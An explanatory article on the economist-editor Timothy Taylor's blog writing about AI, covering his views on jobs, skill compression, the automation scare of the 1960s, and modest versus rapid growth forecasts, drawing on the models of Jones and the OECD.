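# Timothy Taylor on the Economic Promise and Risks of AI

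## Who is Timothy Taylor, and how can his view of AI be read from his blog?

Timothy Taylor is an American economics editor and blogger. Since 1987 he has been managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, a quarterly published by the American Economic Association. He also writes Conversable Economist, a blog about economic research and statistics. There he shares the interesting parts of what economists have written about AI, among many other subjects, and occasionally adds his own opinion.

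Taylor expects AI to change many jobs and to lift living standards in the long run by raising what each worker can produce. In August, he wrote on Conversable Economist (2026) that its effect on total economic growth would be "modest for a decade or two, anyway", even if the technology keeps improving very fast. The hard part is the transition, since higher productivity "pretty much always requires change, sometimes disruptive change", as he wrote on the blog in February. He also allows that better health from AI-assisted medical research could matter more to people than the extra growth.

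### The economics behind the position

Taylor writes for readers who already know some economics, and a few of the terms he leans on need explaining.

Productivity growth is the yearly rise in output per hour worked. If a bookkeeper can close nine sets of accounts in the time that eight used to take, her productivity has gone up. When this happens across an economy, people can have more goods and services, or more free time, without working longer. Total economic growth is a wider measure, because an economy also grows when more people work. In April 2026, Taylor presented a report on Conversable Economist from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. According to the report, labour productivity in the G7, a group of seven large rich economies, grew by an average of 0.6 percent a year from 2014 to 2023. At that pace, output per hour would take well over a century to double, compared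 with about 35 years at 2 percent a year. So a forecast that AI will add half a percentage point to yearly growth is a large claim.

A general purpose technology is one that changes production across most of the economy. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who wrote the founding paper on the idea in 1992, attributed "whole eras of technical progress and economic growth" to a handful of such technologies. They named the steam engine and the electric motor as past cases, and semiconductors and computers as likely present ones. Their description appears in *What markets are telling us about ChatGPT as a general purpose technology*, a Faster, Please! newsletter essay from the early days of generative AI. (Economists shorten the phrase to GPT, which is unrelated to the GPT in ChatGPT.) Calling AI a general purpose technology implies that its effects will be broad, but not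 how soon they will show up in the growth figures. Taylor accepts that the effects will be broad but is cautious about their timing.

The phrase "technological unemployment" comes from John Maynard Keynes, writing in 1930. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2016), in *The threat of technological unemployment*, quotes Keynes's full definition of it as joblessness that arises because our discovery of ways to save labour is "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". By this definition, a machine that takes over somebody's job does not cause technological unemployment if new work appears about as fast as old work disappears. People were already worried about this in 1964, when a self-appointed committee of American intellectuals wrote to the president about a "cybernation revolution", in which computers joined to self-regulating machines would need less and less human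 labour. Brookings' *For the last time robots do not cause unemployment* describes the letter as a false alarm.

### The editor

Taylor (2026) says he has been managing editor since the journal's first issue, in the summer of 1987, and counts the Summer 2026 issue as number 157. It is an unusual career for an economist. Taylor (2012) observed in *From the Desk of the Managing Editor* that editing is neither teaching nor research, so universities classify it as "service", along with faculty committees and talks to the local Kiwanis club. In 2011 the American Economic Association decided to make the whole journal free online, back to the first issue. Taylor says this delighted him, and his blog is also free.

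He writes a column in the journal, "Recommendations for Further Reading", which appeared at the end of both the Spring and Summer 2026 issues. On his blog, he does something similar at greater length, several times a week.

Taylor has spent nearly forty years editing other people's drafts into finished articles, and this work also affects what he notices about AI. In a post on Conversable Economist on 13 March 2026, mainly about how badly chatbots retrieve official statistics, he gave his own view that the new tools have "devalued the ability to produce an OK first draft" and raised the value of being able to improve one.

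### Reading a summary post

Most of what he publishes about AI is less direct than that. He usually writes summary posts, in which he introduces somebody else's paper or interview, quotes it at length, and adds comments of his own. A long post may contain only two or three sentences of his opinion. A view counts as Taylor's, rather than one he finds worth repeating, when he states it in his own voice. His choice of what to quote and his approving remarks about it are weaker evidence of what he thinks.

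Taylor gives his own view near the start of "Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?", his 2 March 2026 post on Conversable Economist. "It seems obvious to me that many jobs will change," he writes. He supports this with his experience of running a journal, where the internet changed many of the tasks but did not eliminate the job. He can now look up a cited article from his desk instead of walking into the library stacks, so he checks many more of them.

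He then quotes at length from a paper by the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson about "pro-worker" AI, their term for AI that makes human skills and expertise more valuable. They argue that AI will be more useful as a collaborator than as a replacement, and they want government to nudge firms towards such tools. Taylor clearly likes the paper, calling one of its arguments "a key point" and remarking that one of its examples "stuck with me". But the proposal that government steer AI is theirs rather than his.

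A few sentences are hard to classify by this rule. Late in the same post, Taylor reports the three economists' observation that the US corporate tax code treats spending on machinery better than spending on training workers. He then writes, "That policy difference could be at least equalized." The sentence has no "they write", but it appears in the middle of a summary. The cautious reading is that Taylor is passing on an idea he finds reasonable, which makes the sentence weak evidence of his own views.

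Unlike this mixed kind of post, Conversable Economist's *AI is Coming* (2025), published in December, consists of extracts from an interview with the economist Anton Korinek, under short headings that Taylor supplied. Korinek says that if AI makes labour a much smaller part of the economy, governments may have to tax consumption more heavily, and eventually the capital behind the AI systems. Taylor doesn't indicate whether he agrees, so the post shows only that he thought Korinek's proposals worth his readers' time.

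Taylor's approval can also be more guarded than it looks. In the Conversable Economist post *Automation and Job Loss* (2014), he quoted a passage from the 1960s on technology and employment and guessed that "a lot of contemporary economists could still sign on" to most of it. Strictly, he was describing the profession's view, though he probably counts himself among those economists. He then listed points in the passage that they would now dispute.

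Taylor's choice of sources is stronger evidence of his own views when he returns to the same person. David Autor, a labour economist, is the subject of a post on 16 January 2026, a co-author of the paper in the post of 2 March, and the source of a comment that Taylor called "pleasantly acerbic" on 30 March. Three appearances in under three months suggest that Autor's way of thinking about work is close to Taylor's own, though they don't show that Taylor agrees with every detail of Autor's argument.

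### The posts by date

Taylor was writing about machines and jobs well before today's AI tools existed. His post on the fears of 1964 dates from 1 December 2014. By 2026 AI had become a regular subject of his blog, though far from the main one. The index of Conversable Economist (2026) lists 47 posts from 12 January to 17 April of that year, and seven of them have AI in the title. The others cover topics such as tariffs, housing, Social Security, stablecoins and the economy of North Korea.

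The first of the seven posts, on 16 January, presents the Autor interview. Taylor introduces it on Conversable Economist as "some snippets that caught my eye" and adds almost nothing beyond advice to read the whole interview. "US-China Competition for AI Markets" followed on 20 January.

On 16 February he discussed a review of the research on AI, productivity and labour markets by Eric Fruits and Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics. His own views are easy to identify in this post. He opens by calling the evidence so far "pretty thin", and ends by saying he strongly suspects that no high-income country can avoid the new AI technologies if it wants to remain one. The six themes he sets out in between are Fruits and Stout's, apart from his occasional asides.

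In March, Taylor published the posts on pro-worker AI and on statistics, followed on the 30th by "The Flaws of Overconfident AI". That post starts from the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that AI tools do not rate their own confidence accurately. Taylor agrees, and adds on Conversable Economist that AI companies' focus on fully autonomous work is unrealistic and "also a public relations disaster", because it advertises how AI can replace workers rather than how workers might use AI to get more done. This is among the sharpest judgements in his AI posts of 2026, and it is clearly his own.

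The post of 17 April, "AI and Future Growth", needs more careful reading. Taylor reports the OECD's estimates of what AI could add to productivity growth and does his own calculation to convert the highest of them into dollars for the US economy. He introduces the calculation with "say that AI raises US economic growth" by that amount, so he is using it to illustrate scale, not as a forecast. He also warns in the post's first sentence that all such predictions depend heavily on their assumptions.

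Taylor wrote about AI and trade some time after 4 May, in a post on the same page as Conversable Economist's *Snapshots of Global Defense Spending* (2026). The post draws on work by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed, who used a language model to sort detailed US import categories by how closely they relate to building AI. Waugh found that AI-related products made up 23 percent of US imports through 2025, up from 15 percent in 2023. About half of that trade is computer hardware, and the rest is electrical, networking and cooling equipment and specialty materials. Taylor himself says only that it "seems plausible" that AI will increase world trade, whatever happens with tariffs and geopolitics.

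Taylor states his view on growth most clearly in the post of 7 August. His posts from February onwards contain more of his own opinion than those from December and January. This is most likely because the two interviews leave little room for comment, so the difference is weak evidence that he had become more opinionated.

### Writing about his own journal

The August post discusses "AI and Our Economic Future", a paper by the economist Charles Jones from the Summer 2026 issue of Taylor's own journal. Taylor discloses this in a parenthesis. He writes that he has no financial conflict of interest, since the journal and the blog are both free, but confesses to "an intellectual conflict of interest" because he finds the work his journal publishes interesting. He also mentions his job elsewhere, for example in Conversable Economist's *Laying Off Workers* (2026), where he cites a 2022 article from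 the journal on Danish labour market policy and notes that he is the journal's managing editor.

Jones's paper was one of two in a symposium, the journal's word for a group of papers on one theme. The symposium on AI comes first in the contents list of the Journal of Economic Perspectives (2026), ahead of larger or more technical ones on tariffs and on statistical method. The second paper, by Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin and Nadav Tadelis, uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to many companies' models, to describe how businesses buy and sell the use of large language models. The three economists found that the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen roughly a thousandfold, and that models with openly available weights cost about 90 percent less than comparable closed ones. The leading models change often, and none dominates across all uses. Taylor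 reproduced both abstracts when he announced the issue, and chose Jones's paper for the post in August.

The conflict of interest hardly affects how to read what Taylor says in his own voice, since he is entitled to find a paper from his journal convincing. It does make his choice of papers weaker evidence of his views, because a managing editor has reasons to promote an article whether or not he shares its conclusions. It is also a reason to compare his summary with the original. In his abstract, Jones calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up economic growth, and warns that the bottlenecks which delay the benefits of AI may bring its dangers closer. Taylor's post is mostly about the delay. He gives the possibility of much faster growth a few sentences, in which he finds full automation "hard to imagine", and does not mention the warning about dangers. He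 did not hide these points, since he printed the whole abstract on the same blog, but the emphasis on a modest effect is partly his own.

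## Does he expect mass unemployment, and what does he think workers need?

Taylor does not expect mass unemployment. He expects AI to end some jobs and alter many more, with most of the harm falling on the people who have to change their work. He set out his reasoning most fully on 1 December 2014, in a post about the automation fears of the 1960s.

### The automation scare of the 1960s

The US unemployment rate rose from 5.0 percent in June 1959 to 7.1 percent in May 1961, with a ten-month recession in between. Many people blamed machines. Taylor quotes a February 1961 *Time* article reporting that automation was starting to eliminate office jobs as well as factory jobs, and that many new industries no longer hired more people than they put out of work. Three months later, in the same speech that called for a Moon landing, President Kennedy asked Congress for a programme to retrain several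 hundred thousand workers.

By August 1964 unemployment was back to about 5 percent, but the worry persisted, and President Johnson signed a law creating a national commission on technology and automation. When the commission reported in February 1966, the rate was 3.8 percent. According to Conversable Economist, the commission distinguished the general level of unemployment, which depended mostly on total demand for goods and services, from the displacement of particular workers. Technology had more influence on who lost their jobs, and where. The commission therefore said that technology "eliminates jobs, not work", meaning that there would be other jobs for displaced workers as long as demand kept pace with the economy's growing capacity to produce.

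Taylor concludes that the real issue is how a workforce makes the transition. The US economy absorbed technological shocks for decades without a steady rise in unemployment, but industries declined in some places and grew in others, and workers faced constant pressure to become more skilled. When he mentions the 1960s to people who fear for jobs today, they usually reply that modern computers and robots are totally different. He agrees that the machines are different but says this misses the point.

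He also concedes that today's changes could turn out to be profoundly different from any before. He writes that nobody can prove otherwise, but he is "highly wary" of such claims because they have often sounded plausible and then looked weaker a few years later. He adds that the commission's line held for the 1960s, and that people disagree about whether it will continue to hold.

The episode is good evidence that people can mistake a recession for a technological upheaval. It is weaker evidence of what happened to the displaced workers, because the unemployment rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for a job. A machinist who gave up looking would have lowered the rate, just as one who found new work would have.

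### Jobs that disappear and jobs that change

Taylor accepts that technology can wipe out whole occupations. His post of 2 March 2026 on Conversable Economist opens with the 350,000 telephone switchboard operators working in the US in 1950, whose job "just went away". The tractor was a major reason the number of American farmers fell in the first half of the twentieth century. Almost every sizeable village had a blacksmith for much of the nineteenth century, but by 1900 too few remained for the census to give them their own category.

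He contrasts these cases with his own job as an editor, which survived the internet and which he thinks he now does better. The examples show that both outcomes are possible, but not which is more likely. The number of tasks in a job probably matters. Automating one task could end the job of an operator, who mostly connected calls, but only change the job of an editor, who does many things.

Studies of particular workplaces offer more direct evidence about AI. Taylor's 16 February post on Conversable Economist covers research on call centres, accountants, law students, software developers and translators, among others. He says these studies consistently find substantial gains in both the quantity and the quality of output, but the gains are uneven. A tool may be very reliable up to a certain level of difficulty and very unreliable beyond it, and people who have seen it work well start using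 it on tasks it does badly. Several of the studies therefore recommend set procedures for checking what the tool produces.

The weaker performers usually gain the most from AI, which narrows the gaps within an occupation. Eric Fruits and Kristian Stout, whose review Taylor is summarising, call this "skill compression". Taylor suggests in an aside that it may help to explain signs of falling employment among young workers in fields exposed to AI. If each beginner gets more done, a firm may need fewer of them. Suppose a call centre receives 10,000 calls a week and each recruit can answer 500, so it needs 20 recruits. If an AI tool lets each recruit answer 625, the centre needs only 16. It would keep all 20 only if the number of calls grew by a quarter, for example because the service had become cheaper. A study of productivity inside one workplace doesn't show whether demand will grow like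 this.

Another reason not to generalise is that researchers have tended to study jobs where large gains seemed likely from the start, so Taylor says it would be "clearly incorrect" to extrapolate the results to the whole economy. This caution applies to pessimistic forecasts as well as optimistic ones, since a tool that replaces a fifth of the recruits in a call centre may do very little on a building site. The review also finds that AI seems to be producing a surge of new companies with fewer employees than start-ups used to have, because the tools do work that once required extra hires or co-founders. Taylor notes that nobody yet knows how many will last.

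Skill compression is less welcome to people who already have the skill. David Autor raises a similar concern in an interview that Taylor excerpted on 16 January. Autor says employers pay people for their expertise, which loses much of its market value when a machine takes over their work. He is not worried about a shortage of jobs and says "we're running out of workers".

Autor worries about adjustment costs, the losses that workers, firms and places bear while an economy moves from old kinds of work to new ones. In the passages that Conversable Economist quotes, he argues that the transition always causes such losses unless it happens quite slowly, because people rarely switch to a very different occupation in mid-career. A translator's children may choose data science instead, but that does not help the translator. He expects the damage from AI to be less concentrated than the damage from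 the surge of Chinese imports in the early 2000s, which hit particular towns in the American South. The US has lost millions of clerical jobs over the last few decades, but nobody spoke of a "clerical shock" because those jobs were spread across the country.

Autor's account fits Taylor's own view from 2014, in which total employment holds up while particular people lose out.

### Collaborator or replacement?

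How many people lose out depends partly on whether AI works better with people or instead of them. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, which Taylor discusses in his post of 2 March, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that in most cases AI will be more effective as a collaborator. A tool that replaces a worker has to be nearly flawless, they say, because nobody will tolerate a spreadsheet that invents numbers. But a tool that assists a worker can be useful even if it is far from perfect, as a stethoscope is to a doctor, because the expert supplies the judgement. Taylor raises no objection to their conclusion.

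Since then, AI has become much better at working alone. The Remote Labor Index measures how often evaluators judge an AI agent's work on real paid freelance projects to be at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent. In the same comparison, two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each scored about 21 percent.

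A client who gets acceptable work from AI on two projects in five still needs someone who can recognise the three failures, so the argument for collaboration still describes many jobs today. But that argument depends on AI being unreliable, and the success rate rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. The index also leaves out physical work, and it doesn't test people and AI working together, so it can't show whether collaboration is better or worse. Its results are, however, evidence against Taylor's remark of 30 March that the AI companies' focus on fully autonomous work is unrealistic.

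Even if collaboration works better, companies may not choose it. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson argue that developers and employers have poorly aligned incentives and that a pervasive "pro-automation ideology" pushes them towards replacing workers. The Hamilton Project, the Brookings economic policy programme that published their essay, reports that Acemoglu divides technologies into five types, of which only those that create new tasks are unambiguously good for workers. Technologies that level out expertise, for example, may raise or lower the value of a worker's knowledge. AI has great potential to create new tasks, Acemoglu said, but "this is not the direction that AI is going".

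### Could AI do the new jobs too?

All of this assumes that people will have new work to move into. The strongest objection is that AI could learn the new jobs too, perhaps faster than people can. *Why Humans Are (Probably) Not Headed for the Glue Factory*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, disputes a popular version of this argument: tractors could do what horses did, so horses became obsolete, and AI can do what humans do. By this argument, the past two centuries are a poor guide because earlier machines took over some tasks and left people better at the rest.

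Most of the critics who make this case are addressing economists or the public, not Taylor. Kevin Drum, who blogs at Jabberwocking, calls it "badly misguided" to focus on what AI can do now, and expects it to slowly replace practically everyone, including university professors. The newsletter Slow Boring challenges the hope that customers will always want a human touch, arguing that machines may never replace someone like Lionel Messi, but the vast majority of people are not superstars at anything. It sees this prospect as hopeful, because it would free people from toil, provided that society plans for it.

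Taylor's 2014 reply only partly meets this objection. He is right that many people have wrongly declared their own time unique, which is a good reason to demand strong evidence. But if machines could do nearly all the new work as well as the old, helping people through the transition would not be enough, because there would be few jobs for them to move into. In the August 2026 post on Conversable Economist, Taylor doubted full automation partly because AI cannot create more land or natural resources. That is a good reason to expect energy and physical goods to remain scarce, but it does not guarantee that producing them will require human labour.

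He returned to the subject in the autumn, in a post on the same page as Conversable Economist's *All About Tariffs*. He observed that some people fear AI software will be so cheap that it causes mass unemployment, while others fear that data centres and chip plants will be ruinously expensive. He joked that he was confident AI "will not be both cheap and expensive at the same time". But a technology can cost a fortune to build and very little to use, and an employer choosing between an AI system and a person cares about the price of use.

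Arnold Kling, an economist and blogger, criticises Taylor by name in *Overblown, you say?* He objects to a passage where Taylor says that past fears about automation "turned out to be overblown", though Taylor adds that this doesn't prove that current fears are. Taylor had quoted a 1927 warning about displaced workers from the US labour secretary, James J. Davis. Kling notes that unemployment hit 25 percent within five years. Most economists blame the Great Depression on a collapse in spending, as the 1966 commission would have done, so the timing does not show that Davis was right about the cause. But Kling's example does show that a reassuring two-century average can include years of great hardship.

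Some economists have produced much gloomier estimates than Taylor's position suggests. In *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, Wang and Wong (2026) build a model in which AI learns from workers, makes them more productive, and displaces them if they and their employer cannot agree on new terms. When they fit the model to US data, productivity triples but employment falls by 23 percent, with half of the loss in the first five years. The 23 percent figure depends on particular assumptions, and the same model can produce other long-run outcomes, including one with unlimited AI and higher employment.

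The Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* describes a survey of economists whose views are closer to Taylor's. Most expect somewhat faster growth without a sharp break from the past. But if AI improves rapidly, which they consider unlikely but plausible, they foresee greater inequality and the loss of millions of jobs. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* attributes the range of forecasts to disagreement over how capable AI will become and how quickly it will spread through the economy. Taylor grants rapid progress in capability, so his case depends mostly on slow adoption.

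### The employment figures so far

There was no sign of mass unemployment in mid-2026. The unemployment rate for all American workers was 4.1 percent in June, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026). That is lower than in August 1964. For recent graduates aged 22 to 27, the rate was 5.7 percent, and 47 percent of those surveyed by the job site ZipRecruiter said AI had already affected hiring in their field.

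The most discussed evidence that AI is to blame comes from the payroll company ADP, whose records cover millions of workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used these records to compare occupations by how well AI can do their tasks. They estimated a 13 percent decline in early-career employment in the most exposed jobs, according to Transformer. By June 2026 the team had extended the data to April, and the effect had not faded, Fortune (2026) reports. Brynjolfsson said the effect persisted when he excluded the technology industry. Higher interest rates are also an unlikely cause, because they hit construction and similar trades hardest, and those trades are the least exposed to AI. Employment has grown where AI amplifies what people can do, which supports the distinction between collaboration and replacement.

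These checks make the finding harder to dismiss, but they don't establish that AI caused the decline. Chandar (2026), in *AI and Labor Market Trends*, labels the results "Correlations, not causal". By contrast, Brookings cites work by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, who found in a government survey that unemployment had risen less in occupations more exposed to AI. But that survey is much smaller than the ADP records and poorly suited to tracking narrow age groups. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, concludes that AI's effect on total employment is probably small but may partly explain why new graduates are struggling.

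The figures so far are consistent with Taylor's expectation that particular groups will suffer while total employment holds up. They can't rule out a larger effect later, and most of them predate the models of November 2026.

### What workers need

The 1966 commission wanted the government to help displaced workers by guaranteeing a minimum family income and acting as employer of last resort, offering useful public jobs to the long-term unemployed. It also called for 14 years of free public education, lifelong training and retraining, a national computer system to match people to vacancies, and help for families to move out of declining areas.

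Taylor remarked in 2014 that these recommendations sounded "fairly extreme" by contemporary standards, but that the list "seems quite relevant today" as a set of areas for concern. He called this a depressing commentary on half a century of public policy. He was endorsing the commission's priorities, but did not endorse guaranteed incomes or public employment.

His own preferences are clearer in his post of 27 February 2026, "Laying Off Workers: Cheap vs. Expensive", which presents a study by Yann Coatanlem and Oliver Coste of 250 large corporate restructurings. Laying off one worker cost 31 months of average pay in Germany, 38 in France, 52 in Italy and 63 in Spain, but only 7 in the United States. When failure is so expensive, companies avoid risky new projects. American technology firms, by contrast, responded to ChatGPT within weeks. Meta cut about a quarter of its workforce, then hired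 roughly 10,000 engineers and spent heavily on AI computing. This flexibility helped Meta change direction, but it did little for any dismissed employees who lacked the skills the company now wanted.

Taylor writes on Conversable Economist that the trade-off between protecting workers and encouraging innovation may not be as severe as one might fear. Layoffs in Denmark, Sweden and Switzerland cost companies no more than in the US. Coatanlem and Coste credit "flexicurity", in which the government combines higher unemployment benefits with job training and help in finding work. Firms can restructure cheaply, and the public shares the cost of the adjustment. Taylor adds that the US "has lagged far behind other high-income countries" in such efforts. This is the closest he comes to a recommendation, though he doesn't quite say that the US should copy Denmark, and it follows from his view that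 the transition is the hard part.

The proposals to influence the technology itself come from other people. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson set out nine policy directions, including investment in health care and education, stronger antitrust enforcement, and legal protection for workers' expertise. As a precedent for public incentives, they cite a 2009 law that used payments and penalties to spread electronic health records. Use of these records grew from about 10 percent of American hospitals to nearly all of them in less than a decade. Taylor did not say that government should do the same for AI. He came closer to endorsing equal tax treatment for machinery and worker training.

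Steering also has critics. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, draws on the economist Joshua Gans to argue that a technology's effects on jobs emerge from millions of business decisions that the federal government can't plan. ICLE, which published the Fruits and Stout review, recommends enforcing existing law and avoiding new mandates while AI is changing so fast. The health records example only partly answers these objections. It shows that subsidies can spread a known product, but steering AI would require officials to judge in advance which products will help workers.

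Autor favours a "belt-and-suspenders" approach that combines steering with policies for people who lose their jobs, according to *Planning for the AI Jobs Future* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). Taylor's extracts include the part about steering but not those policies. In the autumn, though, Taylor passed on a similar idea from research on trade by Rafael Dix-Carneiro and Brian Kovak. They found that the effects of job losses from imports fade slowly and fall especially heavily on older workers, and they argue for "smoothing policies" to cushion those with the most to lose.

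Platformer, a technology newsletter, lists more specific ideas for AI: wage insurance, incentives to hire younger workers, an overhaul of unemployment insurance, and relocation money, which the commission had already recommended in 1966. Most of these measures, like flexicurity, depend on the worker having another job to take. If the critics are right and AI can do that job too, the commission's income floor would be more useful than its retraining.

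## How much economic growth does he expect from AI?

Taylor expects "modest" growth from AI over the next decade or two. He gives no figure, but the calculations in his post of 7 August 2026 suggest an extra percentage point a year at most. The forecast at the top of the post is his own, though most of the evidence comes from the Charles Jones paper that the post presents.

### Two percent a year since 1870

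Average income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Jones points out that electric power, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during that time, apparently without changing the long-run growth rate. On Conversable Economist, Taylor suggests that the economy may have needed all these inventions just to keep growing at 2 percent. If so, AI could be as important as electricity and still leave the growth rate roughly the same.

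Computing is the most striking case. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Taylor asks whether someone who foresaw this increase in computing power in 1970 would have expected the economy to "just keep tootling along" or most workers to become obsolete.

Jones's explanation is weak links, the tasks that are hardest to speed up or replace and so limit the output of the whole process. Economists also call this the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals that failed in cold weather and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Michael Kremer turned the idea into a model of economic development in 1993. Taylor adds that some parts of a car could probably handle 300 miles an hour, but the car can only go as fast as its other parts allow. He therefore asks what will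 hold the economy back while AI improves, and his suggestions include land, natural resources, and the slowness of organisations and politics.

### If half of the economy's inputs became free

Software accounts for about 2 percent of the US economy. Taylor points out that if all software became free, output would rise, but not without limit. He cites one of Jones's illustrative calculations, in which cognitive labour makes up half of all economic inputs, AI replaces all of it, and GDP rises by only 19 percent.

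That figure depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ), which Taylor leaves out. It measures how readily the economy can use more of one thing to make up for having less of another. If σ is 0.3 and computing becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to labour, firms will use only about 3 percent more computing per worker.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive a formula for the gain. Suppose that the tasks behind a share s of all costs become free and unlimited. If σ is below 1, output is multiplied by

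(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

The formula is easiest to picture when σ is 0.5, because output is then multiplied by 1/(1 − s). If a firm needs five hours of desk work and five hours of physical work to complete an order, and AI does the desk work instantly, the firm can complete twice as many orders, but no more, because the physical work still takes five hours. When σ is close to zero, the economy needs its inputs in fixed proportions. For example, free engines would not increase the number of cars produced if the number of car bodies stayed the same.

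The formula gives these increases in GDP:

| σ | Software becomes free (s = 2%) | One third of inputs become free | Half of inputs become free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 700% |

Taylor's 19 percent for half of all inputs matches an elasticity (σ) of 0.2. It was probably calculated with that value, since the blog Bayesian Investor also gives 0.2 as the elasticity in Jones's model. But the gain is nearly the same in the March 2026 draft by Jones and Tonetti, where cognitive labour is a third of GDP and σ is 0.3. Those values give just under 19 percent, which they print as 18.

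Two months earlier, Jones and Tonetti had worked the same example with a σ of 0.5 and got a gain of 50 percent, according to a passage quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Slow Singularity*. The gain fell by almost two thirds because they chose a different σ; the share of the economy automated was the same. They had warned on the cover of their January draft that "the numbers will change".

Jones and Tonetti choose a low value partly because most studies put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that σ must be lower still. They also point to computers' share of income in the private business sector, which rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. If computers could easily replace everything else, spending on them should have soared as they became cheaper. This is good evidence about past computers,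 which did a limited range of tasks, but weaker evidence about a technology that might learn almost any task.

The formula may also understate the gain, because it holds the output of all other tasks constant. If office workers who lost their jobs to AI became nurses or electricians, they would increase the output of those jobs, and GDP would rise further.

The effect on yearly growth depends on both the size of the change and how long it takes. A gain of 19 percent adds about 0.9 percentage points a year if it takes twenty years, and 1.8 points if it takes ten. Taylor expects changes of this size to take "a few decades", so "modest" is a fair description. With a σ of 0.5, however, GDP would double, which would add 3.5 points a year even over twenty years.

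### The OECD's estimates

On 17 April, Taylor had written on Conversable Economist about an OECD report with much larger estimates. In that report, AI adds 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth if firms adopt it slowly, and up to 1.3 points if it spreads as fast as mobile phones did and its abilities expand.

Francesco Filippucci and three co-authors produced the underlying estimates by combining the productivity gain on tasks where AI helps, the share of each industry's tasks it can help with, and a forecast of how many firms will adopt it. To use invented numbers, a 30 percent gain on 40 percent of tasks in half of all firms would raise productivity by 6 percent, or about 0.6 percentage points a year over a decade.

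Taylor converts the top estimate into dollars. US GDP will be about $32 trillion in 2026, so an extra 1.3 percent would make the economy $416 billion bigger after a year. After ten years it would be 13 percent bigger, or $4.16 trillion. He notes that compounding would make the ten-year figure a bit higher (it comes to nearly 14 percent).

An extra 1.3 percentage points of growth a year is hard to call modest. It would roughly triple the G7's recent productivity growth of 0.6 percent a year. If US income per person grew at 3.3 percent a year instead of 2, it would double in 21 years instead of 35. By the reasoning of Taylor's August post, AI would then have done something that electricity and the internet did not. Taylor did not adopt the OECD's figure as his own forecast, but his August forecast would be wrong if the OECD's fastest case came true.

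Other forecasters expect far less. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, estimates that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. On a $32 trillion economy, 1.5 percent is $480 billion, so the gain Arnon estimates for the whole decade is slightly larger than the OECD's top estimate for the first year. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth. They also cite a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who changed some of his assumptions and got 0.7.

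In his April post, Taylor also asks why the United States seems likely to gain more from AI than Europe. He draws on *Mind the Gap*, a paper by Alexander Bick and four co-authors, who surveyed American and European workers. American workers are more likely to use generative AI, and those who do spend more of their working time on it. Companies with better personnel management also tend to use AI more, and the US has a higher share of such companies. The US has also invested more in information technology since at least the 1990s. The survey doesn't show that good management causes firms to adopt AI, since well-run firms may also have more money or better computer systems.

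### Assumptions and the J-curve

Taylor had already explained in February that these forecasts differ so much because they rest on different assumptions about how many tasks AI can affect, whether it helps workers or replaces them, how fast it spreads, and how long firms take to reorganise. "Choose your assumptions, and you can choose your outcome," he wrote on Conversable Economist. This is also true of his own forecast, as the table of σ values shows.

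In the same post he mentioned that the effects could follow a J-curve, falling before they rise. Suppose a company takes a tenth of its staff off their usual work for a year to redesign its procedures around AI. Its output falls while its wage bill stays the same, so its measured productivity drops. But the new procedures may benefit the company for many years. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026), the review behind Taylor's post, credits this idea to Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. It adds that official statistics may miss some gains, such as better writing produced in less time.

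A J-curve makes early growth figures hard to interpret, because weak growth could mean that AI does little or that its benefits are still to come. But *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Syverson 2026) estimates that US productivity has grown about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, faster than in the 2010s. Syverson doubts that AI alone started the acceleration, because it began when investment in AI was still quite small relative to the economy.

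Taylor suspects that no rich country can sidestep AI. This is consistent with a forecast of modest growth, because small differences in growth accumulate. If AI added 1.3 percentage points a year to one country's growth and only 0.2 to a similar country's, the second would be about a fifth poorer than the first after twenty years.

### How soon could the weak links give way?

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) is more open to rapid growth than Taylor's post suggests, although he thinks it would require machines to take over the vast majority of the weak links. In February, he and Tonetti presented their model from *Past Automation and Future AI*, in which explosive growth was about 75 years away, according to a summary by Balsinde.

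In both simulations in their March draft, automation leads to new ideas, which allow more automation, while the tasks that still need people slow the process. If machines continue to improve as they have across private business since 1950, growth rises slowly to 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than they would have been at a constant growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. It then explodes before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

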